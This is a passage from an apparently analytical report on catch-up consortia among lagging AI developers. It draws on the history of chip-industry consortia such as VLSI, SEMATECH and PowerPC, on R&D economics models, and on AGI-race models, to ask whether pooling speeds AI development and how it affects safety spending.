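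A consortium would be trying to catch leaders whose computing capacity is growing quickly. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) reports that Microsoft's largest site could carry out 23 such runs a month in December 2025. Lee expected another Microsoft site to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. Leaders might build even faster if they saw a rival catching up.

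### Other ways to catch up

A company that lags in computing power may lag less in capability. Abecassis and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending less than the leaders. Good engineering can therefore make up for some missing chips. Laggards also learn from the leaders' models and published work.

Open-weight models trailed closed ones by three to seven months in late 2026, by Raschka's and Epoch AI's measures. That gap is the best indication of how far pooling can take lagging companies.

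Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) estimates the gap between open and closed models from the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. On that measure, open models were 4.4 months behind, which means closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. Mozilla also estimated that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months without any consortium. The rates may well not continue, since Mozilla itself describes a gap that resets with every round of releases.

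A lagging firm can start from an open-weight model without paying for its training. A consortium that trains its own model from scratch could therefore spend heavily and end up with a weaker model than the free one. Abecassis and colleagues object that open weights are an unreliable foundation. Some licenses restrict military or commercial use, and governments may stop developers from publishing models if they become dangerous enough. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data, so a firm can adapt such a model but can't rebuild it.

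Distillation needs far less computing power than discovering the same skills independently, and it doesn't require an agreement with other laggards. But it works only while the laggard has access to a stronger model, and leaders are working together to block it. It also mostly transfers skills the stronger model already has, and it can't reach models the leaders keep private. A firm that relies on distillation alone should therefore expect to stay behind the leaders.

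A single firm can also spend more on its own, which avoids arguments with partners and lets it keep everything it learns. If computing power tracks spending, 30% of Anthropic's current level would cost the firm about $12 billion a year. The five firms in the example would pay $3.2 billion each, or $16 billion in total, for the same effective computing power. Acting alone is cheaper overall, but only a very rich company can afford it, and money may not be enough. Abecassis and colleagues thought in 2025 that Meta had struggled, despite its computing power and data, because it had too few leading researchers. Meta has since recovered at least in part, with a model in fourth place on Arena in November 2026.

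Laggards can combine these approaches. The cheapest plan is probably to start from the best open-weight model and pool resources for the later stages of training, in which the model attempts many problems and learns from its successes. Distant sites can share this work fairly easily because most of it is generating attempts, which they can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The company Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines helped improve QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

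## What happened when lagging chip and computer firms joined forces?

Chip and computer companies that had fallen behind, or feared they soon would, pooled their research several times between the 1970s and the 1990s. Four of the groups they formed are the closest precedents for catch-up consortia in AI. Japan's chip makers overtook the Americans after forming one, and the Americans recovered after forming another, though pooling explains only part of each change. The other two did little for their members in the long run.

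### Japan's VLSI association

In 1974 Japanese computer makers learned that IBM was planning a new generation of large computers, called Future System. According to Kosuke Okuyama, president of the Japanese chip company Floadia, the news alarmed them because they expected IBM to have one-megabit memory chips by 1980. They had just developed 4-kilobit chips, and each fourfold increase took them about three years, so they would not reach one megabit until 1988. IBM dropped its plan in 1975, but the Japanese response went ahead.

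Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba formed the VLSI Technology Research Association in 1976. VLSI, or "very large-scale integration," means putting a great many circuits on one chip. According to Japan's economy ministry, METI, the project cost about 73 billion yen, or roughly $300 million at exchange rates at the time, and the government paid 29 billion yen of it. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan gives a total of 110 billion yen.

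The companies sent researchers to a joint laboratory to work on making finer circuits. They limited the shared work to what METI calls "non-competition fields" and kept competing on products. METI credits the association with developing the most advanced circuit-making techniques of its day, and reports that products based on them brought in more than 2.2 trillion yen in the five years from 1983. Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988.

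The American government and chip makers first responded with trade complaints. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* recounts that the project became a major controversy between the two countries because Americans saw it as the Japanese government "targeting" an industry.

### MCC

In 1982 Japan launched another joint effort, the Fifth Generation project, which was supposed to produce a new kind of computer by 1991. Late that year several American companies, including Control Data, Digital Equipment and Motorola, founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). IBM, the largest computer company, did not join. Members' fees paid for the research, and MCC took no government money for many years. According to the blog Nintil, full members got access to MCC's proprietary technology, while small companies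 could become associates for a lower fee.

MCC's researchers worked on chip packaging, software engineering, computer-aided design and advanced computer architectures, including artificial intelligence. They passed several technologies to the members, and 14 companies grew out of MCC. But many early members made mainframes, and their customers were moving to smaller and cheaper machines. Several of these members merged or left the business while MCC was still running. MCC's board voted to dissolve it in 2000. The Fifth Generation project, which MCC's founders had hurried to counter, had ended years earlier without producing a commercially successful computer.

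### SEMATECH

By the mid-1980s American chip makers were losing money as well as market share. Congress loosened antitrust rules for joint research in 1984, and in 1987 and 1988 fourteen of the chip makers, including IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, joined SEMATECH, a consortium for research on chip manufacturing. The Defense Department paid half of SEMATECH's budget of about $200 million a year because it saw the industry's decline as a possible threat to national security. Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore recalled in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that federal support totaled about $850 million.

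Moore also described how far behind the American factories were. They got 80 to 90% of their silicon wafers through the production line intact, compared with 98% in Japan. Even with the same machines, Japanese plants processed two to three times as many wafers in the same time.

SEMATECH's founders wanted the United States to regain world leadership in chip manufacturing by the end of 1992, but they fell short. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, expected American equipment only to match Japan's by then. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) also predicted that Japanese firms would still make chips more cheaply, because fewer of their chips were defective. SEMATECH tried to rescue the equipment maker GCA, but GCA closed its factory in 1993.

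Three members had left SEMATECH by 1993 (Irwin and Klenow 1996), but most of the others stayed after federal funding ended in 1996 and paid more than they had before (Flamm and Wang 2003, *SEMATECH Revisited*). This is good evidence that members found SEMATECH useful, though it doesn't show how much the consortium helped the industry.

### Why SEMATECH turned to its suppliers

SEMATECH's first plan put more than 80% of the budget into work at its own factory. The consortium would run production lines for memory chips, using technology from IBM and AT&T, and members would learn better manufacturing methods from the lines. The lines cost a lot and achieved little. In Moore's account, some members expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. Members also found they could improve little without running a factory at full volume.

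Meanwhile the American companies that made chipmaking equipment were in trouble. By 1989 four of the top five equipment suppliers were Japanese, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1990). An internal study that year found that SEMATECH's members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. If those suppliers failed, the members would depend on equipment from Japan, the country they were trying to catch. SEMATECH therefore cut its work on manufacturing methods and shifted money to suppliers. By 1991 about 48% of its budget went to outside research, mostly contracts to improve existing equipment or develop new machines.

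The members' wish to keep their methods secret probably made the change easier to agree on, although neither GAO nor Moore gives it as the main reason. Chip makers, like AI developers, have reason to hide their best methods from partners they compete with. A better machine from an outside supplier helps every member that buys it without exposing any member's methods. The Japanese companies had similarly limited their joint research to fields in which they didn't compete.

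The members also compared manufacturing problems in their own factories and told each other which fixes had worked and which had failed. According to GAO, they discovered in many cases that they had been guarding similar trade secrets. They agreed on common methods for testing equipment, so suppliers didn't have to satisfy each customer separately.

In AI, the equivalents of chip-making equipment would be training software, data labeling, networks for linking chips, and tests of what models can do. If the chip industry is a guide, laggards will share these more readily than their best training methods. But suppliers can sell to anyone. The president of the research firm VLSI Research warned that SEMATECH would have a free-rider problem if outsiders got the same benefits as members. If lagging AI companies paid for better training software that the leaders could also buy, the frontier might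 move faster without the gap shrinking.

### The PowerPC alliance

Apple, IBM and Motorola formed their alliance in 1991 to challenge Intel, which made the processors in most personal computers, and Microsoft, which made their operating system. IBM contributed the basic processor design, Motorola its experience in mass-producing chips, and Apple offered a market for the chips. IBM and Motorola staffed a joint design center in Austin, Texas, without government money.

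The partners had a working product quickly. Their first PowerPC processor came out in 1993, and Apple began selling computers that used it in 1994. But the alliance's software plans went badly. Its two joint ventures, Taligent for operating systems and Kaleida for multimedia, broke up around the end of 1995.

The chip business lasted longer, but the partners wanted different things from it. IBM cared most about large servers, Motorola increasingly about chips for cars and network equipment, and Apple about fast processors that would not overheat a laptop. In 2005 Apple announced that it would switch to Intel, the market leader. A lagging AI company could likewise leave a consortium and rent a leader's model if that cost less than helping to build one.

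Intel brought out the Pentium in 1993 and the much faster Pentium Pro in 1995. Its engineers had begun work on both chips before the alliance existed, so Intel didn't start them in response to the PowerPC. Pressure from the PowerPC may still have affected how hard Intel pushed the chips or what it charged for them.

### How much did pooling contribute?

Japan's chip makers had several other advantages. Their government protected the home market from imports, an overvalued dollar made American chips expensive abroad, and they could raise capital on favorable terms. They also automated their factories more than the Americans did, which helped them make fewer defective chips. METI puts government subsidies to the five companies and the association at no more than 0.5% of sales between 1973 and 1984, so subsidies alone can't explain their success.

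Memory chip prices offer some evidence that Japanese manufacturing had improved. Kenneth Flamm calculates in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004) that smaller circuits and cleverer designs should have made memory chips about 30% cheaper each year. Between 1975 and 1985, prices fell by about 37% a year. Flamm suggests that better Japanese production methods, partly due to the VLSI projects, explain some of the difference. Fiercer competition could also explain it, since Japanese companies were entering the world market at the time.

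The American recovery has at least as many explanations:

- The dollar fell sharply against the yen after 1985, which made American chips cheaper abroad.
- A trade agreement in 1986 aimed to stop Japanese companies from selling chips below cost. It raised prices, though Japanese companies profited from that too.
- Japan's asset bubble burst in the early 1990s, and its chip makers cut their spending on equipment.
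- South Korean companies entered the memory business, in which the Japanese had been strongest.
- Intel gave up memory chips in 1985 and concentrated on microprocessors, just before demand for personal computers took off.

SEMATECH's contribution is easiest to see in equipment. Moore pointed out that the American share of the equipment market began to recover at about the time the consortium's work took hold, but even he said that many factors were involved in the chip makers' recovery. In 1992 GAO found that both chip makers and equipment suppliers had stopped losing world market share, but it did not determine how much of this was due to SEMATECH.

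### Did one consortium provoke another?

There is some truth in the common account that Japanese consortia provoked American ones, which then provoked new Japanese ones, but the causal links are weak. The Computer History Museum's *Consortia pursue storage R&D projects* gives one version of this account, crediting Japan's joint programs in chips and disk drives with prompting American research consortia.

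The VLSI association was a response to a single company, IBM, whereas MCC was a response to a joint project, Japan's Fifth Generation. But Control Data's founder, William Norris, had been planning a consortium like MCC before Japan seemed a threat. The Fifth Generation project mostly affected the timing, by frightening other companies into joining at once.

Flamm and Wang write that the VLSI projects partly inspired SEMATECH's structure. But American firms founded SEMATECH seven years after the VLSI association ended, when they had already lost much of their market. The mere announcement of a consortium would probably not have prompted the same response.

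Japan was also slow to respond. According to the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003), the Japanese industry had almost no joint projects during the 1980s, even though MCC and SEMATECH both began in that decade. A wave of new consortia followed between 1994 and 1998, including Selete, which had a budget of about $100 million a year. Flamm and Wang say that SEMATECH greatly influenced these groups. Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, instead describes policymakers copying their own earlier VLSI project during a slump.

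The two accounts can both be right, and in both the Japanese acted after their industry had weakened. In the most consistent pattern, companies pool their research when they are losing ground or expect to, and other countries' consortia give them a model and an argument for public money. If AI follows the same pattern, other laggards would be more likely than the leaders to imitate a successful catch-up consortium. The leaders would probably respond individually, as Intel did.

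The rivalry between the chip consortia also softened. SEMATECH turned away the Japanese company NEC in 1988, but in 1995 it decided to work with foreign companies on tools for larger wafers. South Korea's Samsung joined Selete. By the end of the decade, the rival groups were helping to write a single international plan for the industry.

### Did a shared roadmap speed up the industry?

The plan had started as an American one. In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas to work out what chip making would need over the next 15 years. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes how 11 working groups set targets for each part of the process. SEMATECH helped organize the meeting and later became the base for the roadmap's operations.

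A roadmap is useful because a new generation of chips needs many new machines and materials at the same time. If the machine that prints the circuits arrives in 1997 but the right chemicals don't arrive until 1998, the factory has to wait. Suppliers could see from the roadmap what the industry would need and when, and which missing piece was most likely to delay everyone.

Each generation shrank the smallest feature on a chip by about 30%, which halved the area that a circuit element took up. If a generation takes *T* years and the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays the same, the cost of a circuit element falls each year by

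1 − 0.5^(1/*T*).

That comes to 21% a year when *T* is three and 29% when it is two. Over ten years, the number of elements that fit in a given area grows about 10-fold on the three-year cycle and 32-fold on the two-year cycle.

The cycle did get shorter. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, recorded when any manufacturer first used each new circuit-printing process to make chips in volume:

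| Period | Average years per generation |
|---|---|
| 1969–1993 | 3.0 |
| 1993–1995 | 1.3 |
| 1995–2001 | 2.2 |
| 2001–2005 | 2.1 |

Whether the roadmap caused this depends partly on when the change began. In 1992 SEMATECH adopted a plan that emphasized introducing new technology faster, but the 1992 and 1994 roadmaps still assumed three-year steps. The industry then introduced one generation a year early, and the roadmap didn't plan for another two-year step until the 1997 edition. If the faster cycle began in 1993, as these data suggest, the roadmap followed the acceleration. But the industry's 2005 roadmap dates the change to 1998, which would mean the two-year plan came first. Aizcorbe and colleagues consider any date from 1993 to 1998 plausible.

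Bill Spencer, who had led SEMATECH, explained that a group of companies had discussed a two-year cycle and "decided it was possible and therefore desirable," according to the National Research Council's *Semiconductors* (2002). The decision put great pressure on equipment suppliers, who had to produce each new generation of machines in two years instead of three.

Competition is another possible cause. South Korean firms had become major producers by the 1990s and Taiwanese firms were growing fast, so American companies had reason to hurry with or without a roadmap. Intel was also catching up on its own. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, calculates that Intel trailed the memory makers by three years in 1991 and caught up in 1997 by moving to a new generation every two years while others took three. That explains why Intel's chips improved faster, but not why the most advanced chips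 in the industry did so before 1997. Intel may have helped to set the pace after that.

Flamm still credits the coordinated effort with speeding up the industry for more than a decade. The evidence better supports a more limited claim, that the roadmap probably did more to sustain the two-year cycle than to start it. Once suppliers believed that everyone would move every two years, they had to prepare for it, and their preparations made the schedule achievable. Flamm had described the same process occurring before the roadmap existed, when each company kept to the expected schedule because it believed its competitors would. This behavior fits the definition of racing used here, and the roadmap gave companies a published schedule for it.

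In 2004, Flamm raised the possibility that the roadmap, which he described as a truce among fierce competitors, could also slow the industry down. Companies, however, ignored its slower targets. The 1999 edition forecast a return to a longer cycle, but the next generation arrived in 2001, after two years. The 2000 edition forecast three-year steps after 2005, yet the two-year cycle lasted until 2014. The roadmap had no penalty for being early, and a company that beat the schedule could gain customers. An AI consortium that wanted to use a shared schedule to slow down would have to change that incentive.

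### Where the comparison with AI fails

A chip company that rushed a new chip might lose money and customers, but it did not expose its rivals or the public to a possible catastrophe. The closest parallel was financial harm to other firms. Some equipment makers complained that SEMATECH had pushed the move to larger wafers too early, so they paid to develop machines before chip makers were ready to buy them. This history can therefore help show whether pooling moves the frontier faster, but it provides no evidence on whether developers under pressure cut their safety share.

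SEMATECH also differed in membership from the AI consortia of 2026, which leave out the companies that set the pace. SEMATECH's companies accounted for about 80% of American chip-making capacity and included the country's strongest producers. They lagged behind Japan, but most of the American industry took part when they discussed the pace.

Coordination probably also matters less for speed in AI than in chipmaking. A chip factory can't move to the next generation until dozens of suppliers are ready, so a common timetable was very useful. An AI developer also depends on suppliers, above all for chips, but it can often improve its models on the machines it already has by changing the software or the training data.

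## Do firms that research together spend more or less on research?

They can do either. In economic theory, the answer depends mainly on how much of each firm's research already reaches its rivals, and on whether the partners agree on budgets or only share results. In practice, SEMATECH's members probably spent a little less than they otherwise would have, while Japanese firms in government-sponsored consortia may have spent somewhat more. Firms that spend less can still progress as quickly if they share results, because each also learns from its partners' research.

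### A model of two rivals

The standard model comes from *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988). Two firms that make the same product first decide how much research to do and then how much to sell. Research lowers the cost of making each unit. Economists often use the same model for research that improves a product, since a better product gives customers more for the same cost.

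If firm 2's research lowers its own unit cost by *x*₂, the spillover lowers firm 1's unit cost by *βx*₂, where *β* lies between 0 and 1. Firm 1's unit cost is therefore

*A* − *x*₁ − *βx*₂,

where *A* is the cost without any research. Firm 1 pays *γx*₁²/2 for its research, so a cut twice as large costs four times as much. When the firms sell *Q* units in total, the price is *a* − *bQ*.

The solution starts from the last decision. Once the research is done, each firm chooses the most profitable quantity given what the other sells. Firm 1 then sells

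*q*₁ = [(*a* − *A*) + (2 − *β*)*x*₁ + (2*β* − 1)*x*₂] / 3*b*

and makes a profit of *bq*₁² − *γx*₁²/2.

The result depends on the term (2*β* − 1). Firm 2's research helps firm 1 through the spillover, which contributes 2*β*, but it also makes firm 2 a stronger competitor, which contributes −1. Firm 1 loses from its rival's research if less than half of the benefit spills over, and gains if more than half does.

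Firms that decide on research separately keep adding to it until a little more would cost as much as it earns. Both end up doing the same amount, *S*:

*S* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − *β*) / [4.5*bγ* − (2 − *β*)(1 + *β*)].

If they agree on research but still compete for customers, each also counts the effect on its partner's profit. That adds (2*β* − 1) to the factor (2 − *β*), which becomes (1 + *β*), and the joint amount is

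*J* = (*a* − *A*)(1 + *β*) / [4.5*bγ* − (1 + *β*)²].

*J* is larger than *S* only if 1 + *β* is larger than 2 − *β*, which means that *β* must exceed one half.

The table shows the results for *b* = 1 and *γ* = 2, in units of *a* − *A*. Its last row covers firms that agree on sales as well as research.

| | Research per firm, *β* = 0.2 | Total sales, *β* = 0.2 | Research per firm, *β* = 0.8 | Total sales, *β* = 0.8 |
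|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate research, separate sales | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| Joint research, separate sales | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.04 |
| Joint research, joint sales | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.84 |

With low spillovers, the partners do less research because neither is trying to take customers from the other by getting ahead. With high spillovers, they do more because they no longer hold back for fear that the other will get most of the benefit for free. Spending changes even more than research does, since the cost rises with the square of *x*. Cooperation cuts spending by 64% when *β* is 0.2 and more than triples it when *β* is 0.8.

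### Sharing results and agreeing on budgets

In this model, firms cooperate only by deciding together how much research each will do. The fraction that spills over, *β*, stays the same. Members of a real consortium usually try to share more, and in 1992 Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang analyzed ventures that share everything, which raises *β* to 1.

Flamm and Wang explain the result using "effective research," a firm's own spending plus *β* times its rival's. Full sharing produces the most effective research if the members set their budgets together, but the least if each sets its own, because each can wait for the others to pay.

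An example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that 20% of research spills over without any sharing, and that a firm's cost cut equals the square root of its effective research spending, which matches the research costs in the previous example. Setting the outcome without cooperation to 100 gives:

| | Research spending | Cost cut achieved |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 100 | 100 |
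| Joint budgets, no extra sharing | 38 | 62 |
| Full sharing, separate budgets | 15 | 50 |
| Full sharing, joint budgets | 78 | 114 |

In the last case, the members spend 22% less than before and still achieve 14% more, so someone who looked only at their budgets would wrongly conclude that the consortium had slowed research.

Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, show that splitting an industry-wide research venture into two competing ones sometimes lowers prices for customers. That is a reason to leave some firms out of a venture, though the finding concerns prices, not safety.

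### A leader outside the venture

Models of research cooperation generally assume that every firm joins, as Flamm and Wang point out. A catch-up consortium leaves out the leaders, so the models need some adapting. The simplest way is to treat the consortium as firm 2 and the leader as firm 1 in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. The leader's most profitable amount of research is then

*x*₁ = (2 − *β*)[(*a* − *A*) + (2*β* − 1)*x*₂] / [4.5*bγ* − (2 − *β*)²].

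If the consortium keeps most of its results to itself (*β* = 0.2), a stronger consortium makes the leader do less research. In the numerical example, the leader cuts its research from 0.26 to 0.24 when the consortium raises its own from 0.26 to 0.36. The leader loses customers, so it has fewer sales over which to recover the cost of research. If *β* is 0.8, the leader benefits from the consortium's work, sells more, and does slightly more research.

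This contradicts the hypothesis that a stronger challenger makes every company speed up, at least when the challenger is a consortium that keeps its results to itself. But the firms in this model divide a market, and neither gets a reward for being first. The leader may respond differently if being first is worth a great deal.

SEMATECH's members tried at first to keep outsiders from benefiting. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that equipment makers that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Non-members and the equipment makers objected strongly, and SEMATECH dropped the rule in late 1991, though members could still get new machines six to nine months early.

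Investors seem to have expected outsiders to gain. Flamm and Wang describe a study by John Horrigan of how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. Shares in members that both made and used chips, such as IBM, rose strongly, while those in members that only made chips hardly moved. There was also some evidence of gains for companies outside the consortium.

### What SEMATECH's members spent

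Irwin and Klenow compared two explanations of what SEMATECH did for its members. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members spend less on research because they stop duplicating one another's work. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, they spend more because they bind one another to pay for research that helps everyone but that none would fund alone.

Irwin and Klenow's data covered 71 American firms classified as chip companies between 1970 and 1993. Only six of SEMATECH's 14 members were among them, because the sample left out companies such as IBM whose main business was something else. Research spending by these six rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterward, while spending by non-members rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. New companies may explain part of the non-members' increase, since a young firm can spend heavily on research before it sells much. They therefore compared each firm with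 its own past, and allowed for its age and for changes that affected the whole industry.

Irwin and Klenow estimated that SEMATECH lowered its members' research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. At the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, a cut of 1.4 points comes to about $300 million a year, or 9% of what all the firms in the sample would otherwise have spent. They took this as support for the sharing hypothesis.

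The comparison shows only how members changed relative to non-members. The estimate would be the same if SEMATECH had pushed non-members to spend more while its members' budgets stayed the same. Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 current and former members about their total research spending. Of the five that answered, three reported no change and two reported a decrease.

Flamm and Wang reanalyzed the data and found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped their results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets, and had reported a cut of 1.04 points that should have been 0.01. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making or designing chips. Flamm and Wang removed unsuitable firms, added new ones and extended the data to 1998. Most of their estimates still pointed to lower spending by members, but the margins of error were so wide that Flamm and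 Wang put little trust in the result.

Even if spending definitely fell, there would be at least two possible explanations, and we couldn't tell which was right from spending figures alone. Members may have stopped repeating one another's experiments, which wouldn't slow progress. Or they may have slowed progress by agreeing to compete less hard in research, as the partners do in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model when spillovers are low.

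Sharing can also lead firms to spend more. Flamm and Wang describe two companies that must finish the same preliminary projects before starting their own. Suppose the preliminary work costs 60, each company's own project costs 30, and each would earn 80. Alone, a company would pay 90 to earn 80, so it does nothing. If they split the preliminary work, each pays 60 to earn 80, and both go ahead. Total spending rises from nothing to 120, even though neither company duplicates the other's work. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which firms do both joint and private research, and each makes the other more productive.

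### Japan's government-sponsored consortia

Japan offers a much larger sample than SEMATECH. In *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), Branstetter and Sakakibara report that firms that often joined such consortia spent more on research and that their research was more productive. The evidence on spending is fragile, though. In the *Supplemental Materials* to the published version (1998), each additional consortium is associated with 1.4% to 1.9% more research spending between 1983 and 1989. When Branstetter and Sakakibara compared each firm with itself over time and allowed for general trends, that figure fell to almost zero. Firms that joined many consortia may have spent a lot on research anyway.

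The patent results held up better in the same kind of comparison. Each extra consortium was associated with about 2% more US patents for a given amount of research spending, although the margin of error was almost as large as the effect.

*Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development* (Sakakibara, 1999) found that the change in a firm's research spending after it joined a consortium varied with the mix of industries among the members. The study followed 155 firms for up to six years before and after they joined their first consortium, along with 112 similar firms that did not join one. Joining a single-industry consortium was associated with a 34% drop in research spending, joining an average one with a 13% rise, and joining a highly diverse one with a 38% rise. Sakakibara's explanation is that firms from different industries have more to teach one another, and a firm has to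 do its own research to absorb what its partners know.

The 34% estimate calls for caution because it applies to single-industry consortia, which were far from typical in the data. The average consortium scored 0.8 on a diversity scale that runs from zero to about one.

In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara measured research results, in the form of patents, instead of spending. For about 145 consortia, they compared members with similar outside firms by counting patents in the technologies each consortium worked on. In the strictest comparison, taking part raised a firm's patenting by about 5%. Consortia did better when they focused on basic research and when their members worked on similar technologies. There was weaker evidence that they did worse when their members sold competing products.

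These findings are consistent with each other if sharing a technology is distinguished from sharing a market. Two firms that work on the same technology but sell to different customers understand each other's results and lose little by sharing them. A consortium's design seemed to matter more than the size of its budget, although the budget data were rough and could have hidden an effect.

Members also appear to have held discoveries back. The government required many consortia to own the patents that came directly from joint work. Compared with outsiders, members' patenting leveled off or fell between the fourth and eighth years, when many consortia were ending, and then rose sharply. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms waited to patent until the consortium ended so they could keep the patents themselves, though the firms may also have needed time to build on what they had learned.

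A later study found a larger benefit in Japanese robot research, where firms became 13% more productive after working with the government, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019). The government was involved in all these Japanese projects and often put money into them, so they are a better guide to programs like IndiaAI's than to a private agreement.

### Do research ventures help firms collude?

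Partners who meet to plan research can also talk about prices. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's example with high spillovers, firms that agree on sales as well as research sell 19% less than firms that agree on research alone. They also do more research, because they keep more of the gains.

Sovinsky, an economist at the University of Mannheim, looked for signs of collusion in American research ventures formed between 1986 and 2001. In 1993 the Justice Department made it easier for a company to escape prosecution by reporting a cartel it belonged to. The change made collusion riskier but didn't affect the scientific benefits of joint research. If firms joined ventures only for the research, the new policy should have had little effect on their decisions to join.

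Instead, the probability of joining a venture fell by 41% among computer and chip makers, 34% among telecommunications firms and 33% among oil refiners. These large drops suggest that some firms had joined partly to collude. The evidence is indirect, because Sovinsky observed which firms joined, not what they said to one another.

In AI, contacts that help firms agree on prices could also help them agree to slow their releases. Such an agreement might reduce the danger from racing, but it could also be a cover for selling less at a higher price.

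### Would an AI consortium spend more?

Nobody has measured the spillover rate *β* for AI research, and it probably differs from one kind of work to another. In a 1990 correction to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expect general research to spill over more than applied development. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, which suggests that a lot of knowledge spreads between firms, though they can still keep a particular training method secret for a while.

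The consortia of 2026 mostly lack the joint budgets that make full sharing productive in Kamien, Muller and Zang's model. Members of the Nemotron coalition and Project Tapestry can therefore wait for someone else to pay, though Nvidia reduces this problem in the Nemotron coalition by supplying the computing power.

If a consortium does avoid duplicated work, its effect on safety depends on how the members use the savings. Take a firm that spends 90 on capability research and 10 on safety, and suppose that pooling gives it the same capability results for 72. It can do one of three things with the 18 it saves:

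- Keep it as profit. Neither capability nor safety work changes, but the safety share rises from 10% to 12% because the total budget is smaller.
- Spend it on more capability research. The firm gets results that would previously have cost 108, so it moves faster, and the safety share stays at 10%.
- Spend it on safety. Capability research continues at the same pace, and the safety share rises to 28%.

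The first case shows that a consortium can raise a member's safety share without making anyone safer. SEMATECH's members may have kept some of their savings, since Irwin and Klenow found that the members' profits rose relative to other chip firms'. Lagging AI companies seem more likely to spend their savings on moving faster, because they join a consortium to catch up.

The firms in these economic models decide only how much to research and how much to sell, so safety isn't among their choices. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin conclude that firms do too little research from society's point of view, whether they cooperate or not. But research in their model only makes products cheaper, so the conclusion doesn't carry over to research that also raises the chance of a disaster.

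Safety findings probably spread more easily than training methods, because companies often publish them and have less reason to hide them. If so, each firm has little incentive to pay for safety research that its rivals will get for free, and a consortium with a joint safety budget could increase spending on it. This is an inference from the models' high-spillover case, and it holds only if firms gain something from safer products, since otherwise they would have no reason to fund the research even together.

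## Does a consortium add a racer or remove several?

A consortium reduces the number of racers if its members were already serious competitors and now build one model together instead of several. It adds a racer if each member was too far behind to worry the leaders alone, but the combined group is strong enough to worry them.

In two recent economic models, fewer rivals mean less risk of disaster, so a consortium that removes several racers would help and one that adds a racer would do harm. A third model implies the opposite. All three models describe AI races in general, so applying their results to consortia is an inference.

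### The same resources, split among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of developing AGI first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of the total into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster.

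A simple contest illustrates one reason. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. If there are two equal firms and one speeds up by 1%, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5% in relative terms. With five equal firms, the same speedup raises it by about 0.8%. The gain is larger in a crowded field because rivals hold more of the total chance of winning, which leaves the firm more to take from them relative to what it already has.

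Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms are competing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size below which extra resources can lower the risk and above which they raise it. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, the risk can fall when there are few competitors because firms can do more safety work while also developing faster.

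Above the critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win.

When existing racers form a consortium, the number of racers falls and the average resources per racer rise. Suppose five firms have 20 units of resources each and three of them combine. The industry still has 100 units, but three racers now hold 60, 20 and 20. If three is below the critical size, both changes should reduce risk, although a lopsided race may not behave like an even one. If the market is still above the critical size after the merger, having fewer racers reduces risk, but having more resources per racer increases it. The theory doesn't give the critical size for the real AI industry.

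This reasoning works less well for a consortium that brings in new money, as Amp has done, and it fails if the members keep racing one another. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A consortium whose members all continue to build their own frontier models supports competitors without limiting their number.

In this model, an additional racer could lower the risk if it were a government-sponsored project that put safety ahead of speed. Such a project could also encourage private firms to be more careful. Government-backed laggards could in principle form one. Project Tapestry includes public institutions, but its goal of outperforming every other AI model makes it a poor fit for this role.

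### When will a lab accept a month of delay?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out how much safer a month of delay must make the world before a lab will accept the delay, and calls this amount the lab's hurdle. A lab with a high hurdle turns down most opportunities to slow down, so a higher hurdle means a faster race.

The model covers a "takeoff" period in which AI does more and more of the work of improving AI. The period starts when AI can automate coding and ends when AI surpasses top human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power goes to capability research. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and customers use the rest.

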